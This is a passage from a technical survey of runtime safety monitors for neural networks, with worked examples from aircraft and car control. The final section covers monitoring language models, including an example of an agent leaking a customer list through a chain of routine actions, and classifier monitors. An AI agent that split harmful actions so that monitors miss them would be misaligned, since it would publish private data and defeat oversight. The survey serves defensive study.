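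Computing time was another obstacle. The time needed to fit a standard SVDD grows with the cube of the number of data points, so twice as much data takes eight times as long. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, reduced this time with a strategy called "decompose and combine". Dividing 800 points into eight groups of 100, for example, cuts the sum of the cubes from 512 million to 8 million, though combining the results adds some work. Liu gives the new computing time as n^(3/2) log n for n data points, so twice as much data takes only about three times as long, and concludes that the detector can run in real time.

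### On/off patterns inside the network

SVDD worked on seven numbers that each had a physical meaning, whereas the centreline network's input is an image made up of 216,000 numbers. The distance between two images is a poor measure of how similar their contents are. If the camera moves slightly, many pixels near edges change greatly in brightness even though the scene stays the same. Layers close to a network's output tend to represent larger features, such as a wheel or a painted line, so researchers began comparing activations in those layers instead.

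Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation to one bit, 1 if the node's output is positive and 0 otherwise. After training, they ran the training images through the network and stored the pattern for every image it classified correctly, with a separate set for each class. In service, the monitor compares each new pattern with the set for the predicted class. If the network classifies a scooter as a car, for instance, and the pattern is unlike any stored for cars, the monitor raises a warning.

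Requiring an exact match would cause too many warnings, so the monitor allows a few bits to differ. The number of differing bits is called the Hamming distance. Suppose the monitor watches four nodes, has stored the patterns 1011 and 1010 for cars, and allows one differing bit. The pattern 1000 passes because it differs from 1010 only in the third bit. The pattern 0101 causes a warning because it differs from 1011 in three bits and from 1010 in all four.

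The tolerance must stay small compared with the number of nodes. In this example, the monitor accepts 2 of the 16 possible patterns with no tolerance, 8 with one bit, 14 with two bits and all 16 with three. Cheng and colleagues chose the tolerance on a separate set of labelled images, increasing it until a warning was likely to mean a wrong answer.

The monitor stores the activation patterns in a binary decision diagram, a branching structure that checks one bit at a time and lets patterns share branches. Lookup time is proportional to the number of neurons monitored, regardless of how many patterns are stored. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the class being checked. In the last layer before the output, these are usually the neurons with the largest positive or negative weights to that class.

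The table gives the paper's results for a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small images. The monitor covered a layer of 40 nodes, and the network misclassified 1.19% of the images. The detection rate and false alarm rate follow from the paper's other figures.

| Bits allowed to differ | Images with a warning | Share of warnings on wrong answers | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
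| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

When the monitor tolerated a difference of two bits, an image with a warning was about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average image, so the pattern helps predict errors. But at that setting the monitor missed 84% of the errors, and with no tolerance it still missed 31%.

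The second experiment used German traffic signs and a monitor for the stop sign alone, covering 21 of the 84 nodes in a layer. As the tolerance rose from zero to three bits, the share of images with a warning fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of warnings on wrong answers rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages match a sample of 240 images, with 8 errors among 79 warnings at zero bits and 6 errors among 11 warnings at three bits. If that was the sample, raising the tolerance removed 66 false alarms and lost 2 detected errors. That is a good trade-off, although 11 warnings are too few to estimate the 54.54% precisely.

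Later work removed the limit on the number of nodes. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a method by Olber and colleagues that stores the patterns as plain arrays and uses a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with many of them at once. The method also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. According to the tutorial, it produced the best detectors of novel inputs at the time.

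### Boxes around the activations

An on/off pattern treats an activation of 0.1 the same as one of 50. A box monitor keeps more information by recording the lowest and highest value of each node. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) extends this to several boxes for each class. Like the monitor of Cheng and colleagues, theirs uses only correctly classified training images and compares a new image only with the class the network predicts.

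A single box often encloses a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example in which two nodes produce five pairs of values: (1.0, 0.3), (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 1.0). A single box around all five pairs spans 0.1 to 1.0 for the first node and 0.2 to 1.0 for the second. It accepts the point (0.6, 0.7), which is far from all five pairs.

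Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide the points into clusters and draw a box around each one. Here, three of the points form one cluster and two form another. Their boxes cover an eighth of the area of the single box, and neither contains (0.6, 0.7). More clusters give tighter boxes, but if every point had its own box, the monitor would reject nearly all new images. To help the designer choose the number of clusters, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into a grid and count the cells that the small boxes touch. In this example, they touch 7 of the 25 cells.

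Boxes also need little memory or computation. Each stores two numbers per node, and checking a new image takes two comparisons per node, whereas Henzinger and colleagues consider Bishop's likelihood computationally demanding. The monitor always accepts the inputs used to build it. A rejection means that, for every box of that class, at least one activation fell outside the recorded range. However, the monitor may also accept a very different input whose activations happen to fall within the same ranges. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of novelty detector in parallel to catch such inputs.

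They also distinguish two kinds of false alarm with different remedies. If the activations fall just outside a box, the designer can enlarge the box slightly. If they fall far outside, the network has processed a normal image in a way that never occurred in training, which suggests the training set is too small.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) combines boxes with on/off patterns. It groups training images with identical patterns, merges groups whose patterns differ in only a few bits, and draws a box around the activations of each merged group. For all images with the same pattern, active nodes pass on their weighted sums unchanged and inactive nodes output zero, so the layers up to that point apply the same linear formula. Each box therefore encloses images that the network processes in nearly the same way, whereas a single box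 for the whole training set would mix many different formulas.

### Guaranteed tolerance to small disturbances

When engineers tried activation monitors on a laboratory race track, small changes in daylight caused false alarms that had not appeared in tests on standard image sets. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers a false-alarm rate of 1% unacceptable for autonomous driving. Enlarging the boxes with more recorded data did not solve the problem, because no recording contains every small variation.

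Cheng's solution is to calculate the effect of small variations in advance. Suppose a node outputs max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). For the training input (0.5, 0.3), it outputs 0.7. If each input number may change by up to 0.1, the output can be as low as 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 or as high as 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. The monitor records the range from 0.4 to 1.0 instead of the single value 0.7. Similarly, if a small change could switch a node on or off, an on/off monitor accepts both states.

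The method guarantees that the monitor will not raise an alarm if every number in a new input is within the chosen tolerance of the corresponding number in some training input. The engineer can apply the tolerance to the pixels or to the activations of an earlier layer. The calculated ranges may include values that could not occur, because the calculation treats each number as if it could change independently. Wider ranges preserve the guarantee but let more novel inputs through.

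On the race track, a network used camera images to choose points for the vehicle to steer towards. The best ordinary monitor raised an alarm on 0.62% of normal images, and the version with the guarantee reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images a second, the average time between false alarms would increase from 16 seconds to 80. Some other monitors never raised a false alarm, but they hardly raised any alarms. The test conditions outside the training data included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. Cheng reports that the detection rate for these conditions stayed roughly the same, but does not give the rate and describes the evaluation as preliminary.

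Attackers can sometimes change a network's answer by altering every pixel very slightly. If the altered image stays within the tolerance of a training image, the guarantee prevents the monitor from raising an alarm, whatever the network's answer. The method is therefore suitable for lighting and sensor noise but not for deliberate attacks.

### Distances between activations

A distance gives a score that increases with novelty, while patterns and boxes give only a yes or no. For a single node, the natural score is the number of standard deviations between its value and its average on the training data. If the values follow a bell curve, 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the average. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan caution that activations often do not follow a bell curve. Without that assumption, only 89% are guaranteed to lie within three standard deviations, so a threshold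 of three could produce false alarms on up to 11% of normal cases.

Checking each node separately also misses unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how activations vary together. For a list of activations z, it is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where μ is the list of average activations and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how closely each pair rises and falls together. For two activations u and v with averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of r, the formula becomes

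D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²).

Suppose r = 0.9, so the two nodes usually rise and fall together. The point (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, which is fairly ordinary, while (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9 because one node is high and the other is low. A box with limits of −3 and 3 for each node would accept both points. When the network sorts images into classes, the monitor typically calculates an average for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one.

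The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data for each average form one cluster, so it fails if they form several. Suppose one node produced training values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5.0 and 5.1, and a new input gives 2.5. The training values average about 2.1, so the new value seems normal because it is less than a fifth of a standard deviation from the average. But it is 2.3 away from the nearest training value, while neighbouring values within each group are 0.1 apart.

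A nearest-neighbour monitor detects this because it makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Its score is

d_k(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖,

where z₍k₎ is the k-th closest set of training activations. With k = 1, a single freak training image can make its surroundings look familiar, so designers often choose a larger k. The distance to the nearest node of the F-15's DCS network is a similar calculation, with a few learned nodes in place of many stored examples. Storing the examples takes memory, and searching through them takes time, whereas a Mahalanobis monitor keeps only the averages and one matrix.

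Earlier studies found that the Mahalanobis distance worked well on some networks and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improves it by dividing each vector of activations by its length before calculating the distance, so that (3, 4), with a length of 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The paper tested this on many networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using five sets of novel images. The new version consistently outperformed the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the nearest-neighbour distance, and had the best average result. ViM, the closest competitor from outside the Mahalanobis family, matched or slightly outperformed it on some networks.

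The paper ranks the methods by false positive rate, which in this field usually means the share of novel images that a monitor accepts as familiar. In a safety system, those are missed detections. Dividing by the length turns both (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), so the monitor can no longer use the strength of the activations, which might have given a warning. The results suggest that the division still helps more than it hurts for photographs, but they don't show whether the same would hold for a camera on an aircraft's wing.

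### Novelty and error

All these monitors measure resemblance to the training data, but an operator wants to know whether the network's answer is right. A network trained to find the centreline on dry runways may also find it on a wet one, because the painted line looks much the same. The same network may be wrong on a familiar dry runway where a strip of fresh tar runs parallel to the line. A monitor working as intended would then flag the wet runway but miss the error on the dry one.

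How closely novelty and error are connected depends on the network's task. If a network can answer only "car" or "pedestrian", its answer for a scooter must be wrong, so a monitor that detects that the scooter is novel has also found an error. Henzinger and colleagues address this case, and treat detecting wrong answers on familiar inputs as a separate problem, called failure prediction. The connection is much weaker for the centreline network, because it estimates a distance, which it may get right on a runway unlike any in its training data.

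The main argument for similarity monitors is that they indicate whether the estimate of a network's error rate applies to a given input. Developers make that estimate from test images, so it applies only to images like them. The network may still be right about a novel input, but nobody has measured how often. An alarm therefore means that training and testing did not cover the input, which can be reason enough to slow an aircraft down.

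The absence of a warning is only modest evidence that an answer is right. In the MNIST experiment, the network misclassified 1.19% of all images. Among images without a warning, the error rate was 1.0% when the monitor allowed two differing bits and 0.4% when it allowed none. The monitor cannot reduce the risk from errors whose activation patterns match those of correct answers.

Wu and colleagues try to reduce that share by also building boxes from the images that the network misclassified. The monitor accepts a new image if it falls only in boxes of correct answers, labels it "uncertain" if it falls in boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. The added boxes provide direct evidence about errors, but a well-trained network makes few errors on its training data. The traffic-sign network of Cheng and colleagues classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, which leaves 2 errors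 per 10,000 images to build boxes from.

Another approach is to train a second network to recognise failures. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) extracts 112 measurements from the activations at each of several points in the monitored network and passes them to a small network that outputs a single score. This takes 15 milliseconds per image, fast enough for a camera that delivers ten images a second. A trained monitor can learn which unusual activations indicate a failure, but it needs examples of failures for training, and its score may be unreliable on inputs unlike those examples.

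Boxes can also support a mathematical proof about the network's output. Proving that a large network is safe for every possible image is usually too difficult, so Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a way to combine a smaller proof with monitoring. Engineers analyse only the last layers and prove that the output is safe whenever the activations entering those layers are inside the box. In service, the monitor checks that they are. Suppose the output is a steering command equal to 2v₁ − v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are activations, and the box limits v₁ to between 0 and 1 and v₂ to between 0 and 0.5. The command must then lie between −0.5 and 2, so it cannot exceed 3 while the activations are inside the box. The proof rules out extreme outputs, but the network could still output 2 when the right answer is 0.

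Similarity monitors can show gradual changes in operating conditions even when no single alarm is convincing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls for detecting such shifts as well as individual novel inputs. It lists resemblance to the training data as just one of several things to monitor, along with sensors, data flow, and the model's response time and outputs. If a monitor normally flags 60 of every 10,000 images and the number rises to 300, any one of the flagged images may be harmless, but the increase is far too large to be chance. The developer can then label a sample of the new images and measure the network's error rate on them.

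## Judging outputs by error bars, confidence scores and rules

A controller that receives the estimate "0.4 m left of the centreline" also needs a measure of how far off the estimate could be. Similarity monitors cannot provide this, because a distance from the training data does not convert into metres of error. Output monitors attach an error bar or a probability to the network's output, or check whether the output is possible given the previous outputs and the physics of the vehicle.

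### The validity index

*Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds* (Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, 1992) introduced the validity index network, which calculates a confidence interval for each of its outputs. The same researchers' patent, *Method and apparatus for pattern mapping system with self-reliability check*, explains how it does this.

The network consists of units that each cover one region of the data. Unit h has a centre c_h and a width σ_h, and its activation for an input x is

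a_h(x) = exp(−‖x − c_h‖² / σ_h²),

which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. To measure how well the network fits, the designer splits the training data into parts, trains a series of networks that each leave out one part, and records the error Eₖ on each point xₖ from the network that did not see it. Each unit then gets three numbers:

- n_h = Σₖ a_h(xₖ), the effective number of data points near the unit;
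- s_h² = Σₖ a_h(xₖ)Eₖ² / (n_h − 1), the variance of the errors there;
- L_h = t · s_h · √(1 + 1/n_h), the limit that should contain 95% of individual errors.

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and grows when there are few data points. The limit for a new input is the average of the units' limits, weighted by their activations:

L(x) = Σ a_h(x)L_h / Σ a_h(x).

Suppose two units both have errors with s = 0.10, but one has 26 effective data points and the other has 4. Their limits are 0.21 and 0.36, so the region with less data gets a much wider interval even though the fit looks equally good. An input that activates the first unit at 0.8 and the second at 0.2 gets a limit of 0.24.

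An input far from all the data might activate the same units at 0.0008 and 0.0002. The weights keep the same proportions, so the limit is still 0.24, which is far too optimistic. Kramer and colleagues therefore add a separate estimate of the local data density,

ρ(x) = Σ a_h(x)ρ_h / (Σ a_h(x) + 1 − max a_h(x)),

where ρ_h is the density of training points around unit h. If both units had a density of 1, the nearby input would score 0.83 and the distant one 0.001. In a test with training inputs between −1 and 1, this measure flagged inputs below −1.1 or above 0.99, which is close to the true limits. In another test, the noise in the data increased with the input, and the confidence interval widened accordingly.

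Liu defined a validity index for each output of the DCS network in the F-15 controller, for use when the network trains on a buffer of data. A validity index suits the DCS network because its nodes also have positions in the data. Liu's index uses statistics that the system collects while the network adapts. In experiments, it indicated poor fit where data were sparse or the network had not learned enough.

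The 95% figure holds only if the errors around each unit are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a constant variance. Kramer and colleagues concede that the errors may not be normal. Constant variance is also doubtful during online learning. If a node has 200 errors of 0.01 before a failure and 5 errors of 0.5 after it, the formula gives a limit of about 0.16, less than a third of the current error. A monitor for a damaged aircraft would have to discount its old errors quickly.

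### Bayesian error bars

NASA's second-generation F-15 controller used a Sigma-Pi network, which has no nodes with positions in the data, so it needed another way to calculate an error bar. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe a program that uses the network's weights and the history of its training data. The program places a band around the correction signal that should contain the true value with 95% probability.

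The Bayesian approach treats each weight as uncertain and reduces the uncertainty as data arrive. The simplest network has one weight w and outputs w·x. Let the noise in the data have a standard deviation of σ, and let the weight have a standard deviation of s₀ before training. After training on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the variance s² of the weight satisfies

1/s² = 1/s₀² + Σ xₖ²/σ².

The 95% error bar on the output for an input x is then

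±1.96 · √(σ² + x²s²).

The first term is the noise, and the second is the uncertainty about the weight. With σ = 0.2, s₀ = 1 and four training points at x = 1, the error bar is ±0.44 at x = 1 and ±1.05 at x = 5. With 100 such points, the error bar at x = 5 shrinks to ±0.44. For a network with many weights, x becomes a list of the rates at which the output changes with each weight, and s² becomes a covariance matrix. The result is exact for a network that is linear in its weights and approximate for others.

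Gupta and Schumann ran three simulations in which the pilot gave a command at 1.5 seconds. In the first, the aircraft was undamaged. The network produced a small correction for inaccuracies in the aircraft model, and the band widened while the network adapted, then narrowed. In the other two, a control surface stuck at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time. The network had to produce a much larger correction, and the band was much wider. One of these failures brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, where the correction oscillated widely and the confidence was very low.

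In these runs, the band was therefore wider when the situation was more severe. Gupta and Schumann did not count how often the true value fell inside the band, so the 95% is a calculated probability that the simulations did not test. The calculation assumes that errors are normally distributed and that the network can represent the true relationship. For example, if the true relationship is y = x² and the one-weight network trains only at x = 1, it learns a weight of 1. At x = 5 it then predicts about 5, with an error bar of ±1.05 or less, but the true value is 25.

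Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues report in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the program needs only two settings, which engineers can calculate from preliminary information about the noise in the system and its sensors. The variance could also signal when to stop and restart learning in flight. However, the program cannot distinguish the best solution from a local one, where the error is lower than for any similar set of weights but not the lowest possible. A network that settles on a local solution can produce a poor correction with a narrow error bar.

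*Performance Estimation of a Neural Network-Based Controller* (2006) covers both approaches, the validity index for DCS networks and confidence levels for Sigma-Pi networks. It also estimates how much each weight influences the output and how far each weight can be trusted. A later method, in *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression*, fixes the interval and calculates the probability that the error lies inside it. In an example with one weight and four training points, the probability of an error below 0.5 is 97% at x = 1 and 65% at x = 5. This method is convenient if engineers know the largest error the aircraft can tolerate.

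Error bars also need testing on data that was not used to set them. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues assessed a network that tracks sleep from recordings of brain activity. Its developers had tested its answers thoroughly, including on 7,200 samples with expert labels, but the error bars they built were unreliable on new data. The network also tended to classify novel data as wakefulness, and the working system did not monitor for novelty. Nabney and colleagues recommend such monitoring for any safety-critical network.

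### Softmax confidence and calibration

A classifier chooses among named classes, so its natural error bar is a probability. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that sum to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The simplest output monitor raises an alarm when the largest of these probabilities falls below a threshold. It needs almost no extra computation, and researchers use it as the baseline for other methods.

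The table shows a hypothetical network that classifies an object in front of a taxiing aircraft as a vehicle, a person or an animal.

| Case | Scores | Vehicle | Person | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 4, 2, 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| All scores doubled | 8, 4, 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Original scores divided by 2 | 2, 1, 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor raises an alarm on the original image but not when the scores double. Yet the scores may double without any new evidence. In a simple network with no biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every score. A novel input that produces strong activations can therefore receive a very high probability.

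The probabilities must also sum to 1 over the available classes, even when none of those classes is right. Training adds to the problem because the usual loss, −ln p for the correct class, keeps falling as the scores grow, even after the network classifies every training image correctly.

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that trained networks could be overconfident on novel inputs. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan illustrated this by training a network on handwritten digits and testing it on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a probability of at least 0.95 to one digit.

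Calibration makes a network's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. Suppose a developer tests a network on 1,000 held-out images. The network answers 600 of them with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 540 right (90%). It answers the other 400 with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 240 right (60%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of images, is 7 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

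A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant T before applying softmax. The last row of the table uses T = 2. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out images. The network's answers do not change, because the largest score remains the largest.

Calibration makes the threshold meaningful, but it does not necessarily help the monitor separate right answers from wrong ones. With two classes, temperature scaling leaves the images in the same order of confidence, so the ROC curve does not change. With more classes the order can change, which sometimes helps. In the clothing experiment, T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6 rejected a large share of the novel images while preserving performance on digits. The ODIN method combines temperature scaling with a small change to each input that raises its largest probability, on the theory that familiar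 inputs respond more strongly.

A calibrated probability is correct only on average, and only for data like the held-out images. A network that is right 90% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.9 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't serve as an alarm because it is the same whether the network is right or wrong.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of networks trained for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer. Their answers tend to differ elsewhere because they depend partly on chance.

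Suppose three networks all give one image the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for vehicle, person and animal. For a second image, they give (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.75, 0.15). The average is again 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so a monitor that examined only the average would treat the images alike. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and a common score for disagreement is

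entropy of the average − average of the entropies.

For the first image this is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and for the second it is 0.90 − 0.59 = 0.31. The first image is ambiguous to all the networks, perhaps because the object is too far away to identify. The networks have learned different rules for the second image, and more training images like it would probably help.

When several networks estimate a distance, the spread of their estimates serves the same purpose. If five networks estimate the distance from the centreline as 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 2.1 m, at least one of them is badly wrong.

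Disagreement is not guaranteed to reveal an error, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If none of the training images shows a strip of tar beside the centreline, all five networks may mistake the tar for the centreline and output nearly the same wrong distance. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation as one network, which may be too much for a small onboard computer.

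### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an error measure into an interval, or a set of classes, that contains the right answer with a stated probability. It does not require normally distributed errors or a network that fits well. For the centreline network, the procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside n images with known positions that played no part in training.
2. Run the network on them and sort its errors from smallest to largest.
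3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and let q be the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new image, report the interval from the estimate minus q to the estimate plus q.

With 19 held-out images and α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 0.9 m and the network estimates 0.4 m left of the line, the interval runs from 1.3 m left to 0.5 m right.

If the new image is like the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 when all 20 errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With probability 18/20 it ranks in the first 18 and is no larger than q, so the interval contains the true position at least 90% of the time. Raising the coverage to 99% requires at least 99 held-out images, because with fewer the rank of q would exceed n.

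For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct class. If q is 0.8 for the classifier with T = 2, the output is the set of all classes with a probability of at least 0.2. For the image in the last row of the table, this set contains vehicle and person. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever the set is empty or has more than one member.

The guarantee applies to all cases together, and coverage may be much lower for a particular group. Suppose 400 of 1,000 images produce a set with one member, and all 100 permitted misses are among them. Overall coverage is 90%, but a quarter of the answers that looked certain are wrong. A developer can calculate a separate q for each group known in advance, such as day and night images, but each group then needs enough held-out data.

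The basic interval also has the same width for every image, so it doesn't show which images are hard. A monitor can fix this by dividing each held-out error by another measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble. If the resulting q is 2.5, an image with a spread of 0.2 m gets an interval of ±0.5 m, and one with a spread of 0.8 m gets ±2 m. If the spread is a poor guide to the error, the intervals are less useful, but their coverage is still at least 90%.

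### When new data differ from the held-out data

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the held-out and new cases would be equally likely in any order. Camera images easily violate this. Hundreds of frames from one taxi run show nearly the same scene, so they contain far less information than the same number of separate runs. If all the held-out images come from the morning, the proof does not apply to afternoon images.

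If developers know how the conditions have changed, they can weight the held-out errors to match. Suppose afternoon images make up 20% of the held-out data but 60% of the images in service. Each afternoon error gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each morning error a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the procedure uses these weights when it ranks the errors. This restores the coverage if only the mix of conditions has changed. The weights don't correct for larger errors in the same light, such as those the network makes after the paint has worn off.

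Another approach allows for an unknown change of limited size. If the change can shift the probability of any event by at most δ, the coverage falls by at most δ. A developer who wants 90% coverage and can justify δ = 0.05 aims for 95%. Justifying δ is hard because nobody can measure a change before it happens.

Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the target miss rate after each case:

α_new = α_old + γ(α − m),

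where m is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one case in ten is a miss. The long-run miss rate therefore approaches 10% without any assumption about the data, provided the procedure may report an unlimited interval when the working rate falls to zero.

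This guarantee does not limit when the misses occur. Ten misses in a row followed by 90 hits also give a rate of 10%, but an aircraft can leave the runway during those ten misses. The method also needs the true value soon after each estimate. A forecast of a car's position one second ahead meets this condition because the car's actual position is known a second later, but a camera system without an independent source of position does not.

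### Rules on sequences of outputs

An output can be impossible even if its confidence score is high. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan suggest checking it against domain knowledge, such as the laws of motion, and against earlier outputs.

The laws of motion link the centreline network's two outputs, the sideways distance d and the heading error θ. If the aircraft moves at speed v and the camera takes a frame every Δt seconds, the distance should change by about v·sin θ·Δt per frame. A monitor can therefore require

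|d_new − d_old − v·sin θ·Δt| ≤ tolerance.

At 25 knots (12.9 m/s) with a heading error of 5 degrees, the aircraft drifts 1.1 m sideways in a second. If the network reports that heading for one second, or ten frames, but the estimated sideways distance does not change, one of the two estimates must be wrong. The aircraft drifts only 0.11 m between frames, which is easily lost in the noise, so the monitor should apply the rule over a second as well as from frame to frame.

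Temporal logic is a notation for such conditions over time. It adds operators such as G, "at every time", and F, "at some time within a given period", to ordinary logic. With c for the network's confidence, the rule

G(c < 0.6 → F[0,9] c ≥ 0.6)

requires the confidence to recover to 0.6 within nine frames of any frame in which it is low. The network breaks the rule exactly when its confidence stays low for ten frames in a row. A program can check this with a counter that increases by 1 at each low frame, returns to 0 at any other, and triggers the alarm at 10.

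A variant called signal temporal logic also gives the margin by which a signal satisfies or breaks a rule. If the rule is that confidence must reach 0.6 at least once in the last ten frames, the margin is the highest confidence in those frames minus 0.6. A highest confidence of 0.58 gives a margin of −0.02, a narrow violation, while 0.2 gives −0.4. A designer can use the margin as a score and set a threshold on it.

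The ten-frame requirement removes most isolated false alarms. If 10% of acceptable frames had low confidence independently, ten in a row would occur by chance about once in ten billion. Real frames are not independent, because a shadow across the runway may lower the confidence for two seconds. The rule can also miss a real problem, because a single frame at 0.61 resets the counter. Requiring eight low frames out of the last ten prevents this but causes more false alarms. Waiting for ten frames also delays the alarm by a second, during which the aircraft moves 13 m.

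A correct program for checking a formal rule detects every violation of that rule. This guarantee applies only to the network's outputs, not to whether they match the world, so formal rules cover only part of what safety requires. For example, engineers cannot write a checkable rule that "the network detects every pedestrian", because the monitor has no independent record of where the pedestrians are.

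### Interval observers

If engineers have a mathematical model of the vehicle, a monitor can calculate limits on its true state. An interval observer updates a lower and an upper limit at every step. In *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, Lan (2023) designed one for systems in which a neural network controls the vehicle or models its motion. Unlike an earlier design by Xiang, it allows for disturbances and measurement noise.

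Take a car whose neural network controls the gap to the car in front. In a simplified model, the gap x changes at each step by a known amount u, which includes the effect of the network's command, and by a disturbance of at most 0.1 m. A sensor reads the gap as y, with an error of at most 0.2 m. The observer updates its upper limit U by

U_new = (1 − L)U + L·y + u + 0.2L + 0.1,

where the gain L, between 0 and 1, sets how much it relies on the latest reading. The lower limit follows the same formula with the last two terms subtracted. The formula works because the true gap is at most U and also at most y + 0.2, so it cannot exceed any weighted average of the two.

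Suppose L = 0.5, the limits are 20.0 and 20.8 m, the sensor reads 20.5 m and the gap is closing by 1 m per step. The new limits are 19.05 and 19.85 m. If the minimum safe gap is 19 m, the next state is certainly safe. If the minimum is 19.5 m, the next state may be unsafe, so the monitor raises an alarm before the car reaches it.

The interval stays 0.8 m wide in this example. With L = 0, the observer would ignore the sensor and the interval would grow by 0.2 m at every step. With L = 1, the interval would shrink to 0.6 m, so L = 1 is clearly the best choice here. The choice is harder when the state consists of several linked quantities and the sensors measure only some of them. Xiang's design calculates its two gains before operation by solving linear matrix inequalities, a standard type of problem in control theory. Lan's design needs only one gain.

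The method needs little computation in service, which is its main advantage over full verification. Lan notes that proving certain safety properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, took more than 100 hours. The observer avoids most of this work because it considers only the current situation and the next step. But one step may be a tenth of a second, which is too short to brake. Looking ten steps ahead without new readings would widen the interval in the example from 0.8 to 2.8 m, and the monitor would also have to predict the network's next ten commands.

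The true state is guaranteed to lie within the limits if the model is correct and the disturbances and sensor errors stay within their bounds. This guarantee doesn't rely on probabilities, so a single disturbance larger than 0.1 m can invalidate the limits. The observer can often detect this. After the step above, the next sensor reading must lie between 18.85 and 20.05 m. A reading of 21 m would mean that at least one assumption is false, perhaps because the sensor has failed or the car no longer responds to its brakes as the model predicts. Lan's simulations, which include an adaptive cruise control system, indicate that the observer could detect sensor faults in this way.

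## Monitoring the text and actions of language models in service

The centreline network outputs a distance, which a monitor can check against GPS or the laws of motion. Text has no such reference, so a monitor for a language model has to assess what the text means and, if the model is an agent, what its actions will lead to.

### Why text needs different monitors

A language model chooses each token using softmax probabilities over a fixed set of classes, but these classes are words and pieces of words. If the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 0.5 each, its confidence is low even though either word would be acceptable. It may also give a wrong date a probability of 0.99. No list of classes could cover all harmful answers, because people can phrase the same dangerous instruction in countless ways.

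Harm also depends on context. "Mix equal amounts of the two" is a normal answer to a question about paint, but a dangerous one if the question was about two cleaning products that react to form a toxic gas.

An agent may cause harm through a sequence of actions that are each acceptable. For example, it might open a customer list, compress it and upload a file to a website. Each action is routine in office work, but together they could publish private data.

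### Classifiers for prompts and answers

The most direct monitor is a second language model that classifies the conversation. *Llama Guard* is a widely used example. *D²-Monitor* (2026) describes a version that receives the conversation with a list of 13 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. The classifier outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that apply. The probability it assigns to "unsafe" can serve as a score. The classifier needs only the text, so it can monitor any language model.

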